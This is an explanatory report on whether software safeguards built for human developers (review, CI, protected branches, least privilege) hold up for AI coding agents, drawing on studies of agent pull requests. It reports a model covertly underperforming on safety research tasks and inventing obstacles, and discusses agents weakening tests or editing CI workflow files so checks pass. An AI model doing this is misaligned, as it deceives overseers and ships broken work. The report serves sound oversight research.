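# Are software engineering safeguards built for human developers adequate for AI contributors?

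## How code reaches production and what the safeguards assume

Software teams rarely let one programmer change a running product alone. Before a change reaches users, another person reviews it and automated tests run on it, and the hosting platform blocks it until both are done. Permissions also limit what the change's author can access. Teams developed these safeguards over about fifty years, starting with the formal code inspections that Michael Fagan described at IBM in 1976, and for nearly all of that time people wrote the code.

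Coding agents have changed that. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits code changes with little step-by-step human direction. Products such as Claude Code and Codex take a request in ordinary language and return a finished change. That change usually goes through the same safeguards as a person's, but it isn't obvious that the safeguards work as well on code written by an agent.

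### From branch to release

Suppose an online shop's payment form rejects postcodes that contain a space. A few lines of code can fix this by removing the space before checking the postcode. The shop keeps its code in a repository, which stores every file and the history of every edit, on a hosting platform such as GitHub. It builds production, the live version that customers use, from the main line of that code.

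The developer creates a branch, a version of the code separate from the main line, where her edits affect nobody else. She saves her work there in steps called commits. When the fix works on her own machine, she opens a pull request, a proposal to add her change to the shared code once others have checked it. The pull request shows the diff (the lines she removed and added) and her description of what she changed and why.

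Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each proposed change. Here, a server builds the shop's software with her edit and runs the team's tests. One test might submit an expired card and check that it is refused. She has added another that submits a postcode containing a space. If the team has made a CI result a required check, nobody can merge the change into the shared code until that check passes.

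Meanwhile a colleague does the code review, in which someone other than the author reads the change before the team merges it. He asks whether removing the space will spoil the address labels on parcels. The author answers and changes a line, and he approves.

His approval matters because the main line is a protected branch, a shared line of code that no one can change until the change meets set rules. One rule, required approval, sets how many reviewers must approve. Another requires changes to particular files to be approved by designated people or teams, called code owners. The payments team owns the payment form, so one of its members has to approve too. Two changes that pass tests separately can still break each other, so a busy repository may also have a merge queue, which, as GitHub's *About protected branches* explains, retests each change together with those ahead of it.

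Careful teams then release the change in stages, first to an internal copy of the shop, then to a small share of customers, then to everyone. Microsoft's *Enforce governance with GitHub controls* recommends that a reviewer sign off on production releases and that only the production step have access to production passwords and keys. If payments start failing, the team reverts the change, which means undoing the merge. This restores the code, but it doesn't bring back the orders that failed in the meantime or recall a card number that the form leaked.

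### What each safeguard is for

Code review is meant to find bugs, but it has always been worse at this than programmers expect. In a 2013 study, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. The researchers also sorted 570 real review comments by content. Only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, and just five comments concerned security, while 29% suggested tidier or more readable code. Bacchelli and Bird attribute the gap between expectations and results largely to a lack of understanding. Reviewers struggled to work out why the author had made the change, and finding defects takes more understanding than anything else they want from a review.

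Review also spreads knowledge and responsibility. All but one of the developers Bacchelli and Bird interviewed gave learning as a reason for review, and managers valued having a second person who knew each part of the code. The employee who introduced review at Google told Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, that the main aim was to make developers write code that other developers could understand. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, argues that teams that see review only as a bug filter will be tempted to automate all of it and will lose these benefits without noticing.

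Protected branches let the platform enforce rules a team has agreed on, such as "we always review payment changes", but they do not evaluate the code itself. Microsoft advises teams to treat any control that the platform does not enforce as optional. A file listing code owners is only advisory until someone turns on the setting that requires their approval. GitHub also exempts administrators from a protected branch's rules by default.

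Continuous integration (CI) runs the same tests on the five-hundredth change of the day as on the first, a consistency no human reviewer can match. But it catches only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test for. A test for expired cards, for example, exists because a programmer foresaw that problem or had already run into it.

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. The glossary entry *least privilege* from NIST, the US standards agency, covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users". For example, the developer at the shop can write to her own branch but cannot read the customer database. This limits the damage that a mistake or a stolen password can do, though it doesn't stop her making mistakes.

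A related principle is separation of duties, which divides a sensitive job among different people or roles so that nobody can abuse their access alone. NIST's stated goal, as reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, is to reduce the risk of malicious activity "without collusion". Required approval applies this idea to code, so a dishonest author needs either an accomplice or an inattentive reviewer.

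### The assumptions behind them

These safeguards were developed when nearly every author was a person, so many assumptions about authors did not need to be stated. The safeguards depend mainly on six of them.

| Assumption | Safeguards that rest on it |
| --- | --- |
| Writing code is slower than reading it | Code review, required approval |
| The author understands the change and will answer for it | Code review, code owners |
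| Author and reviewer err independently | Code review, separation of duties |
| An account stands for one person | Protected branches, separation of duties |
| Mistakes happen at human speed | Least privilege as teams practise it, staged release, revert |
| The author has no reason to satisfy a check without doing the work | CI, required checks |

**Speed of writing.** *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) points out that review kept up with writing because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could produce it, not because anyone planned it. In the Google study, more than 25,000 developers made roughly 20,000 changes each workday, usually with one reviewer per change. This was a light load, averaging a little under one change to write and one to review per person per day. An agent can now produce a thousand lines in about a minute, while people read no faster than before.

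**Understanding and responsibility.** When the reviewer asked about parcel labels, the developer could answer because she had written the fix and thought about it. Someone who submits an agent's change may have to ask the agent. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers rarely know how each line came about, and judge who is responsible for a change from cues such as its description, its tests and the contributor's replies. Agents can write all of these, so reviewers often can't tell whether the contributor understands the change.

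There is much less disagreement about who should be responsible. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) compares the views of four prominent practitioners, all of whom leave responsibility for the outcome with the human. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes open-source projects' policies, which generally permit AI help but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. Developers who wrote their own code usually understood it, but a person can accept responsibility for an agent's code without understanding it. One programmer quoted in the comparison of practitioners reports no longer reading much code, while still thinking hard about the design of the system.

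Code review catches more bugs when the reviewer's oversights are independent of the author's. Suppose each overlooks one in ten bugs. If their oversights are unrelated, one bug in a hundred gets past both. If they overlook the same bugs, one in ten still gets through, and the review adds nothing. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that review has always tacitly assumed that one human writes the code and another independently checks it, and that this assumption fails when an agent writes the code. He wants agents to do most reviewing instead, but grants that a model may miss flaws introduced by a model from the same family. He therefore proposes requiring several different reviewing agents to agree. The paper is a position paper with no new experiments, so it doesn't establish how much these agents' errors would differ.

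A human reviewer doesn't share the model's blind spots, but may well share the misunderstanding that went into its instructions. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in public GitHub projects, 40.1% of agent pull requests were seen only by the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agent pull requests seem to get more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work.

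Code review rules assume that each account belongs to one person. GitHub's *About code owners* describes a code-owners file as a list of usernames and teams, and a required approval comes from an account with the right permissions. Agents break this assumption in two ways. The work of agents that run inside a code editor often appears under the developer's own name, as Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) notes, so one account covers two contributors. If an agent has its own account and the developer who instructed it approves its work, which can happen when no special rule prevents it, the record shows two parties although only one person exercised any judgement.

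Microsoft offers a script that rejects pull requests from the Copilot agent's account and requires at least one approval from a human user. The script can only check the account type, so an agent working through a person's login counts as human.

Reverts and staged releases work best when few changes go out at once and someone is watching, because it is then fairly clear which change caused a problem. The principle of least privilege needs no rewriting for agents, since NIST's definition already covers programs, but teams have applied it in ways that also depend on human pace. A developer with more access than she needs types commands one at a time and may well hesitate before deleting a database, whereas an agent with the same access can run a long series of commands before anyone looks. Microsoft therefore suggests rules that block dangerous commands, such as erasing a whole disk, before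 they run.

Some safeguards assume that the author of a change has no reason to cheat. A developer who can't get a test to pass could delete it, but she has little to gain, since the code would still be broken and her colleagues would know who made the change. Some of GitHub's settings make sense only for authors like her. A required check counts as met when its status is "skipped" or "neutral" as well as when it is "successful". Any person or program with write access can set the status of any check, unless the team has specified which app it will accept results from. An agent whose instructions amount to "make the checks pass" could finish the job by weakening the test, unless its training or its other instructions steer it away.

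### What "adequate" means

Agents now write a large share of new code. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) uses GitHub's annual figures to report that more than 40% of the platform's pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. GitHub regards the agent use it can detect as a minimum. How much of this work is merged without human review is less certain. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to near the human rate of about 14% by early 2026. Amplifying found a share of 56% in a much smaller sample of 268 from July and August 2026. Both studies covered only public projects, and they chose those projects differently.

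A safeguard is adequate for AI contributors if it still catches the failures it used to catch and also catches the new kinds that agents introduce.

A safeguard should be compared with its own past record, which was never perfect. Code reviews rarely mentioned security in 2013, so it isn't a new failure if they rarely mention it now. But review also helped teams understand their code, so a replacement that found every defect and left nobody on the team understanding the payment form would still fall short. Osmani points out that the right amount of review depends on what happens when the code breaks, how long it will be used and how many people need to understand it, so a payment form and a weekend project need different amounts of review.

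The two questions can also have different answers for a single safeguard. The shop's postcode test will catch a broken postcode check whoever wrote it, unless an agent has rewritten the test to accept the broken behaviour. A reviewer may spot that rewritten test immediately in a ten-line diff but miss an ordinary bug in her fortieth pull request of the day.

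## What coding agents submit and what goes wrong in it

Whether the safeguards are adequate depends first on what agents submit. Much of the published evidence comes from one dataset, AIDev, and every study that uses it shares its gaps.

### AIDev and its gaps

AIDev is a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests from coding agents on GitHub, covering 116,211 repositories up to 1 August 2025 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026, *AIDev*). It includes five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. (Users star a project to bookmark it, so stars are a rough measure of popularity.) This subset also includes review comments, commits and changed lines.

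Researchers have to recognise an agent's work by the traces it leaves. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, list the ones AIDev relies on: agents' own user accounts, labels that their platforms attach, and commit data that points to a non-human author. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, followed AIDev's Python projects to November 2025 and searched for signs such as branch names beginning with "codex/" or a line naming Claude as co-author. They counted changes without such signs as human, so their human sample probably contains some agent code.

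Siddiq and colleagues calculated that 22 repositories account for half of the 33,596 pull requests, and one repository alone for 8,913. The median repository contributed two. Codex wrote about 65% of the total and Claude Code only 459 pull requests, so averages over AIDev mostly reflect Codex's work.

Nearly all of these changes date from April to July 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models that produced them. The dataset doesn't include private company code. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* that it also leaves out projects that forbid AI contributions. Nachuma and Zibran (2026) note in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* that it doesn't separate changes an agent submitted on its own from those a developer asked for.

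AIDev also lacks counts of changed lines and files for some pull requests, so Siddiq and colleagues used description length as a substitute for size in some of their analyses. That is a weak substitute if an agent writes long descriptions of small changes.

### What projects merge and what they turn down

Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* that projects had merged 71.5% of all 33,596 pull requests. The rate varied widely by agent and task.

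| Agent | Pull requests | Merged, all tasks | Merged, documentation | Merged, bug fixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 92% | 82% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 61% | 42% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 71% | 43% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 74% | 68% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 75% | 57% |

Across all five agents, projects merged 84% of documentation changes but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of changes meant to make the software faster. This is roughly as expected, since a reviewer can check a paragraph of documentation in a minute but has to measure a claimed speed-up. Unmerged changes were larger on average and failed more automatic checks. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge.

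Ehsani and colleagues then sampled 600 rejected pull requests to find out why projects had turned them down, though 38 had since disappeared. The most common reason was neglect, with 228 closed before anyone meaningfully engaged with them. Another 142 duplicated work in a different pull request, and 99 failed the project's build or tests. Reviewers found only 34 to be wrong or incomplete, but nobody had assessed the neglected ones, so the number of faulty changes is surely higher.

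Code problems were more prominent among bug fixes. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, read 326 fixes that projects had closed without merging. Of these, 22.1% addressed a problem that another pull request had already solved, 18.1% failed tests, 15.3% were wrong or incomplete, and only 2.1% failed to build. The agents had more trouble solving the problem, or finding one that nobody else was solving, than writing code that would run.

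### How much a merge rate says about quality

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) suspected that merges and rejections are a poor measure of an agent's ability. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, they read 717 closed pull requests by hand, all from AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars and all with at least one human comment.

Of the 353 rejected pull requests, 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as a broken test or a reviewer's remark that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, because they were duplicates or had been opened only as a trial. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. The agent's failures therefore account for between 36% and 69% of these rejections, depending on how many of the unexplained ones were also due to the agent.

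Merges are just as hard to interpret. Of the 364 merged pull requests, 79.1% had no visible round of feedback or correction by a reviewer, including 165 of the 167 from Codex. The code may have been good, or nobody may have read it closely, and the record would look the same either way. Siddiq and colleagues found that the median Codex pull request outside security work closed after 0.02 hours, a little over a minute. That is too short for a careful review on GitHub, though the developer may have read the code before opening the pull request.

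Yoshioka and colleagues compared the 33,596 agent pull requests with 6,618 human ones from AIDev to find which features predict a merge. They measured 64 features of each pull request, such as its size, its description, the discussion around it and the submitter's history. They then fitted a statistical model to each group and checked how much explanatory power it lost when they removed one family of features. Facts about the submitter accounted for 69% of the explanatory power for human pull requests and 76% for agents'.

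Most of the predictive power came from one of these facts, whether the same person submitted and merged the change. This was true of 57.6% of merged human pull requests and 77.5% of merged agent ones. Developers who open a change and have the right to merge it seldom reject it, so a high merge rate for agents partly reflects developers accepting work they had asked for themselves.

Each additional reviewer comment raised the odds of a merge by 2.7% for human pull requests and lowered them by 2.8% for agents' pull requests. Yoshioka and colleagues suggest that a long discussion of an agent's change may reflect how much correction it needs. But Nachuma and Zibran found that receiving at least one review was the strongest predictor that an agent's change would be merged. These results are compatible if reviewers choose changes that look promising, then give up on those that turn out to need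 a lot of repair.

### Agents compared with people

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the fairest comparison of merge rates. It matches 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 to 567 that the same developers made without it in the same projects. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Because the same people submitted both groups, differences in their reputation can't explain the gap.

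Among merged pull requests, 54.9% of the agent's and 58.5% of the human ones were merged without revision. When the agent's pull requests needed revision, nearly half the cases involved fixing bugs. In a sample of merged pull requests, 39.9% of the agent's had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of the human ones. Combining purposes was often harmless or even welcome, as when a new feature came with its tests, but it gives the reviewer more to check at once.

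Claude Code's merge rate in this study is 25 percentage points higher than in AIDev, partly because the AIDev figure includes pull requests that were still open. The rest of the difference is presumably because the two studies sampled different projects and developers.

A pull request's record after merging is a better guide to its quality. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones from popular Python projects, and checked how often each group was linked to commits that introduced bugs. The agents' changes were about as prone to defects as people's, or slightly less so, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. However, developers mainly gave the agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, so the two groups weren't doing equally difficult work. The comparison also covers only merged changes, from which reviewers and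 tests had already removed some faults.

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) is less favourable to agents. It found that developers later removed 7.3% of the functions and classes that agents had added, compared with 4.1% of those that people had added. The median time to removal was 3 days for agents' code and 34 days for people's. The agents' code may have been bad, or developers may use agents for experiments and temporary pieces that they never intended to keep. Nachuma and Zibran give a similar reason for not treating reverts as a measure of faults, since a team may also undo a change because it has redesigned something.

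### Security

The gap between agents' and people's merge rates is much wider for security work than for other changes. Siddiq and colleagues searched the AIDev subset for security terms, read all 2,598 matches and kept the 1,293 agent pull requests whose main purpose was to prevent, detect or repair a security problem. Projects merged 61.5% of those that had closed. The merge rate was 79.2% for 634 human security pull requests from some of the same repositories, 17.7 percentage points higher. For changes unrelated to security, the gap was 6.2 points.

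One explanation is that the agents' security code was worse. Another, which Siddiq and colleagues favour, is that reviewers held agents to a stricter standard where a mistake could let an attacker in. Agents' security pull requests drew more than twice as many comments as their other work, and took a median of 3.9 hours to close, compared with a few minutes for the rest. Both explanations can easily be true, because a reviewer who has seen several bad fixes from an agent will be more careful with the next one and may reject a change she would have accepted from a colleague.

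Another possible explanation is size. When Siddiq and colleagues sorted the agents' pull requests by the length of their descriptions, most of the difference between security work and other work disappeared.

| Length of description | Security changes merged | Other changes merged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |

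Three quarters of the security pull requests fell into the longest group, where merge rates are low for all kinds of pull requests. This table compares agents only with agents, so we can't tell from it how much of the 17.7-point gap with people is also due to size. People's security pull requests took a median of 7.0 hours to close, longer than agents' did, which is some evidence against the view that reviewers examined the agents' work with special care. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing reviewers the same change under an agent's name and under a person's.

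Open distrust of AI seems rare. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 219 rejected security pull requests and found that reviewers cited distrust of AI-written code in 1.8%. But projects closed 38.8% without explanation, so some distrust may have gone unrecorded.

The same study has more direct evidence about the code. Rabbi and colleagues also started from AIDev, but used a different list of search terms and had a Gemini model check the matches, which left 675 security-related pull requests. They ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns, on each project before and after the change. In 104 cases (15.4%) the change set off at least one new warning. The most common types were:

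- search patterns so inefficient that a carefully chosen input could stall the program
- commands to the operating system built from unchecked input
- file paths that could let a user reach files outside the intended folder.

About half of the 853 warnings came from 15 rejected Copilot pull requests, so the number of affected pull requests is more informative than the number of warnings. Rabbi and colleagues' figures for the five agents add up to 51 of 354 merged pull requests (14.4%) with a new warning, compared with 29 of 219 rejected ones (13.2%). If reviewers had been catching this kind of flaw, it should have been less common in the merged pull requests than in the rejected ones.

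Semgrep can raise false alarms and miss real flaws, so 14.4% is not the share of merged changes that an attacker could exploit. Rabbi and colleagues also did not scan human pull requests for comparison, so the result may just reflect code review's long-standing weakness at catching security flaws.

Researchers have been measuring how often AI writes vulnerable code for several years. The best-known figure comes from Pearce and colleagues, who found that about 40% of Copilot's completions in security-sensitive situations were vulnerable. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) points out that such studies mostly examined suggestions or freshly generated code rather than whole pull requests. It also notes that experiments with programmers using AI assistance reached partly conflicting conclusions.

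In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents using current models copy security flaws from the surrounding code. They removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects at a place where a memory error was known to have occurred, then had the agent write the missing piece from a short description. In a memory error, a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for it, which attackers can often exploit.

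Sun and colleagues tested coding agents on 20 tasks, each in two versions. In one version, similar code elsewhere in the project contained the check needed to prevent a security error, and in the other that code was less secure. They then ran a known attack against the agent's code. Across models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4% lower when the similar code was less secure.

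In a second set of 96 tasks, the agents wrote a new web application alongside existing ones that they didn't need for the job. When the existing applications were insecure, the share of correct and secure solutions was only 3.4% lower on average than when there were no existing applications. The effect therefore depends a lot on how closely the existing code resembles what the agent has to write. Telling the agents to follow the existing style made them copy more flaws, and warning them to be careful reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

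The agents often had the knowledge they needed. When asked afterwards to review their own vulnerable code, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. They were also asked why they had written it that way, and in 76.5% of cases they pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project. Human programmers copy from neighbouring files too. The experiment compares secure surrounding code with insecure surrounding code, so it can't establish whether agents copy flaws more than people do.

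### Failures typical of agents

People also write wrong code and duplicate each other's work, but some of these failures look different when an agent is the author. A reviewer who relies on habits formed on human colleagues' code may miss them.

The most basic problem is code that looks plausible but is wrong. Alam and colleagues describe an agent's fix for inconsistent handling of division by zero that reviewers rejected as invalid. Struggling human authors often give some warning, such as clumsy code or a vague explanation, but agents write fluently whether or not the code is right. Rabbi and colleagues found that 70.4% of commit messages in agents' security pull requests explained both what had changed and why, whereas earlier research they cite found that about 44% of messages lacked one or the other. Yet 45.6% of the well-explained commits belonged to accepted pull requests, compared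 with 58.0% of the poorly explained ones. Much of that difference comes from Codex, which wrote poor messages and had most of its work accepted, but the result still suggests that a good explanation is weak evidence of good code.

A pull request's description can also fail to match the change. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) warns that agents generate these descriptions without human oversight and could therefore mislead reviewers on a large scale. A description might mention a safety check that the code lacks, and a hurried reviewer who reads the description first may think she has seen it. The average difference between agents and people seems small. Pham and Ghaleb measured how closely the text of a pull request matched its individual commits and got a similarity score of 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people. For single commits, the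 agents' messages scored higher than people's. A rare description that is badly wrong would barely change these averages.

Duplicates are easier to count, and they made up 142 of the 562 rejected pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues could still examine. Alam and colleagues report that 31.8% of Copilot's rejected bug fixes were for bugs already solved elsewhere. A person who plans to spend two days on a bug will usually check first whether someone else is working on it. Starting an agent takes so little effort that a developer may skip this check, or deliberately start several attempts and keep the best. Running several attempts is sensible for the developer, but it lowers the agent's merge rate and can leave someone else to sort through the spare ones.

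Agents sometimes invent dependencies (packages of outside code that a program needs) by producing a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. Usually the build then fails and no harm is done. But if an attacker registers the invented name and publishes malicious code under it, the build succeeds. The three lists of rejection reasons, by Ehsani, Alam and Rabbi and their colleagues, have no category for invented packages. Cases that broke the build would probably appear there as build or test failures, so these studies can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

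The copying that Sun and colleagues measured can also spread one error across many changes. If the payment form in the online shop lacks a check and an agent uses it as the model for a refund form, the shop has two vulnerable forms, and the next agent has two bad examples to follow. A team of people can also repeat a mistake, but their habits differ, and some of them will add the check without thinking about it. There is less variety when one model writes most of the code. A reviewer who sees the changes one at a time may find each of them consistent with the rest of the project, which normally counts in a change's favour.

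### Worse work without saying so

The agent appears to be trying in all of these cases, but OpenAI reported an exception in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles during some AI safety research. To measure this, OpenAI presented matched coding tasks as either safety research or research into making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version, and it did not disclose that it was doing worse work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

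OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work. It thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. However, OpenAI reports in its safety overview of Astra that the model was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

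Code review can easily miss this failure because the submitted code may not contain a bug. The reviewer sees a partial solution and a reason why the rest was too hard, as they would after an honest failure. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed it too. Comparing matched tasks revealed the gap, but a reviewer with a single pull request has nothing to compare it with. OpenAI measured the effect on AI research tasks, so its figures don't provide an estimate for ordinary product work such as the payment form.

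## Automated tests and build checks as a gate

Automated tests ought to work as well for agents as they did for people, if any safeguard does. Their results aren't affected by a fluent explanation that could mislead a reviewer. They also cost little to run, so a team that receives five times as many changes can mostly buy more computer time.

### What a passing check proves

A green tick beside the shop's postcode fix means that the code built without errors and passed every test. But if no test prints a parcel label, a fix that breaks parcel labels will still pass.

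METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the gap between passing the tests and being good enough to merge can be large. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An automated grader checks each solution with tests from the people who originally fixed the problem, and the agent doesn't see these tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 agent-written patches, nearly all of which had passed the grader. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

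The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' test-passing patches. Some objections concerned style, which tests rarely measure. In other cases, the patch broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

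The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the result doesn't estimate how today's agents perform. Each agent also had only one attempt with no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. I take the result mainly as evidence about tests, because these came from independent people and were hidden from the agent, yet still let through a lot of code that maintainers didn't want.

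In an ordinary project, the agent has more control over the test results than in a benchmark. It may write the tests or edit the checks that run them. Its training may also have rewarded it for passing tests whether or not the code was correct.

### Tests that agents write

Agents often write tests. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that the share of agent pull requests in AIDev's popular projects that added or changed a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Much of the rise came from Codex, whose rate rose from 31% in May to 58% in July, while Devin's stayed at around a third. Haque and colleagues counted test files but did not assess the quality of the tests.

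The best evidence on quality is fairly reassuring. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 pull requests that 391 public Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026, of which 18,375 showed traces of a coding agent. Among pull requests of similar size within the same project, agent-supported ones changed test code more often than human ones (55.0% and 45.8% in a typical project). With all projects pooled, the rates were nearly equal (60.1% and 59.4%) because agents did more of their work in projects that test less.

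Milanese and colleagues report their comparisons as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A ratio above 1 means that the event was more common among agent-supported pull requests.

| What the pull request does | Odds ratio, agent-supported against human | Difference per 100 pull requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds a test | 1.50 to 1.58 | 7 to 10 more |
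| Modifies an existing test | 0.70 to 0.76 | 5 to 8 fewer |
| Deletes a test | 0.51 to 0.77 | 1 to 4 fewer |

The new tests looked much like those that people wrote in the same project. They were also less likely to be empty: 6.4% of the tests in agent-supported changes contained no explicit check of the result, compared with 10.6% of those in human changes. (Some of these tests may do their checking in a shared helper function, which people used slightly more.)

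Milanese and colleagues could build and run 95 of the projects, which let them measure coverage, the share of lines that the tests execute. When a pull request changed both tests and product code, the project's tests ran 51.3% of the new lines in agent-supported changes and 48.1% in human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents did worse in pull requests that changed only tests. Their tests ran 44.5% of the code they targeted, compared with 55.6% for human tests. But only 11 projects had test-only pull requests of both kinds, so this result needs repeating.

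I'd give this study more weight than most of the others here because it is large, is fairly recent, and compares similar cases. But it covers only merged changes, so reviewers and developers had already had a chance to improve the agents' tests. Coverage also shows only that a line ran, not whether a test would fail if the answer were wrong.

The lower rate of modifying tests is more worrying than it looks in the table. Suppose the shop raises its threshold for free delivery from £30 to £50. An old test checks that a £29 order incurs a delivery charge, so it passes whether or not the agent changed the threshold. Someone needs to raise the order in the test to £49, but no failure will prompt them to do it. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which Claude Code, Codex and a third agent could repair failing tests, but did worst on tests that still passed and no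 longer checked the updated behaviour.

A test can also pass without checking much if it uses mocks, which are stand-ins for real components such as a database or another company's server. Programmers use mocks because the real component may be slow, expensive or unavailable during testing.

For example, suppose an agent adds a refund button to the shop. The code sends the amount to the payment company's server, and the test uses a mock server that answers "refund accepted" to any request. The agent's code sends 25 for a £25 refund, but the real server reads the amount in pence, so the customer gets 25p. The test passes every time because the agent built the same misunderstanding into both the code and the mock.

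Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, looked for mocks in more than 1.2 million 2025 commits to 2,168 public Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects that had set up a coding agent. Agents added mocks in 36% of their commits that touched tests, compared with 26% for non-agent commits that did so. In projects where agents were more active, the gap was slightly smaller, at 36% and 28%.

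It's not clear that agents cause this difference. Hora and Robbes counted commits that introduced names containing words such as "mock" or "fake", and a large commit has more chances to include one. Milanese and colleagues compared individual tests of the same length within the same project and detected no difference in how often the tests created mocks. But their estimate was imprecise and missed mocks shared by a group of tests, so the question remains open for Java, and even more so for JavaScript.

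### Changes that edit their own checks

CI follows instructions in a file, which GitHub calls a workflow file. Teams usually keep it in the same repository as the code, so a pull request can change both. If the shop's payment tests keep timing out, an agent working on the postcode form might edit the workflow file to skip them. CI would then follow the edited instructions and report success, even though the pull request had changed the check it was supposed to pass.

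*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) studies how often projects merge changes of this kind without review. It covers 26,999 merged pull requests from public projects with more than 100 stars, all opened in June or July 2025. Of these, 21,855 came from a later version of AIDev and 5,144 from the MOSAIC-3M dataset, which also includes human pull requests.

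Sorting every changed file by its path showed that about 4.5% of agent pull requests in each dataset changed both the application and its infrastructure, meaning workflow files, deployment scripts, and server and container settings. Roughly three quarters of those pull requests touched CI or deployment pipelines.

Such pull requests tend to be large, which could affect how people review them. Soualhi and Suleiman therefore paired each one with a pull request that changed only application code. Paired pull requests came from the same agent, changed the same kind of location in the code, used the same family of programming languages, and either both changed tests or both didn't. Among the candidates that met these conditions, they chose the one closest in number of application files. They excluded about a third of the combined changes because those had no good match, usually because they were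 too large.

The table gives the share of each group that projects merged with no review or comment from anyone except the author.

| Author and dataset | Pairs | Application code only | Application code and infrastructure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 79 | 21.5% | 19.0% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 80 | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| Agents, AIDev | 687 | 47.2% | 43.1% |

Between 43.1% and 56.2% of the agents' combined changes were merged without outside review, half of them within about half an hour. Unreviewed merges were slightly rarer in AIDev when changes touched infrastructure, but more common in MOSAIC-3M, where the sample was small and the difference was borderline statistically significant. The gap between agents and people is much larger than these differences and also appears for ordinary application code.

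One innocent explanation is that many of these authors own the project and are merging their own agent's work. Soualhi and Suleiman tested this on 2,232 MOSAIC-3M pull requests of all kinds from outside contributors, who could not change the shared code themselves. Reviews were given to 82.7% of people's pull requests and 63.6% of agents', a gap of 19 percentage points. After adjusting for size, tests and the project's popularity, the odds of review, which are not the same as the rate, were 63.7% lower for agents. Someone with the right to merge must also have accepted each of these changes, and may have read it without recording a review.

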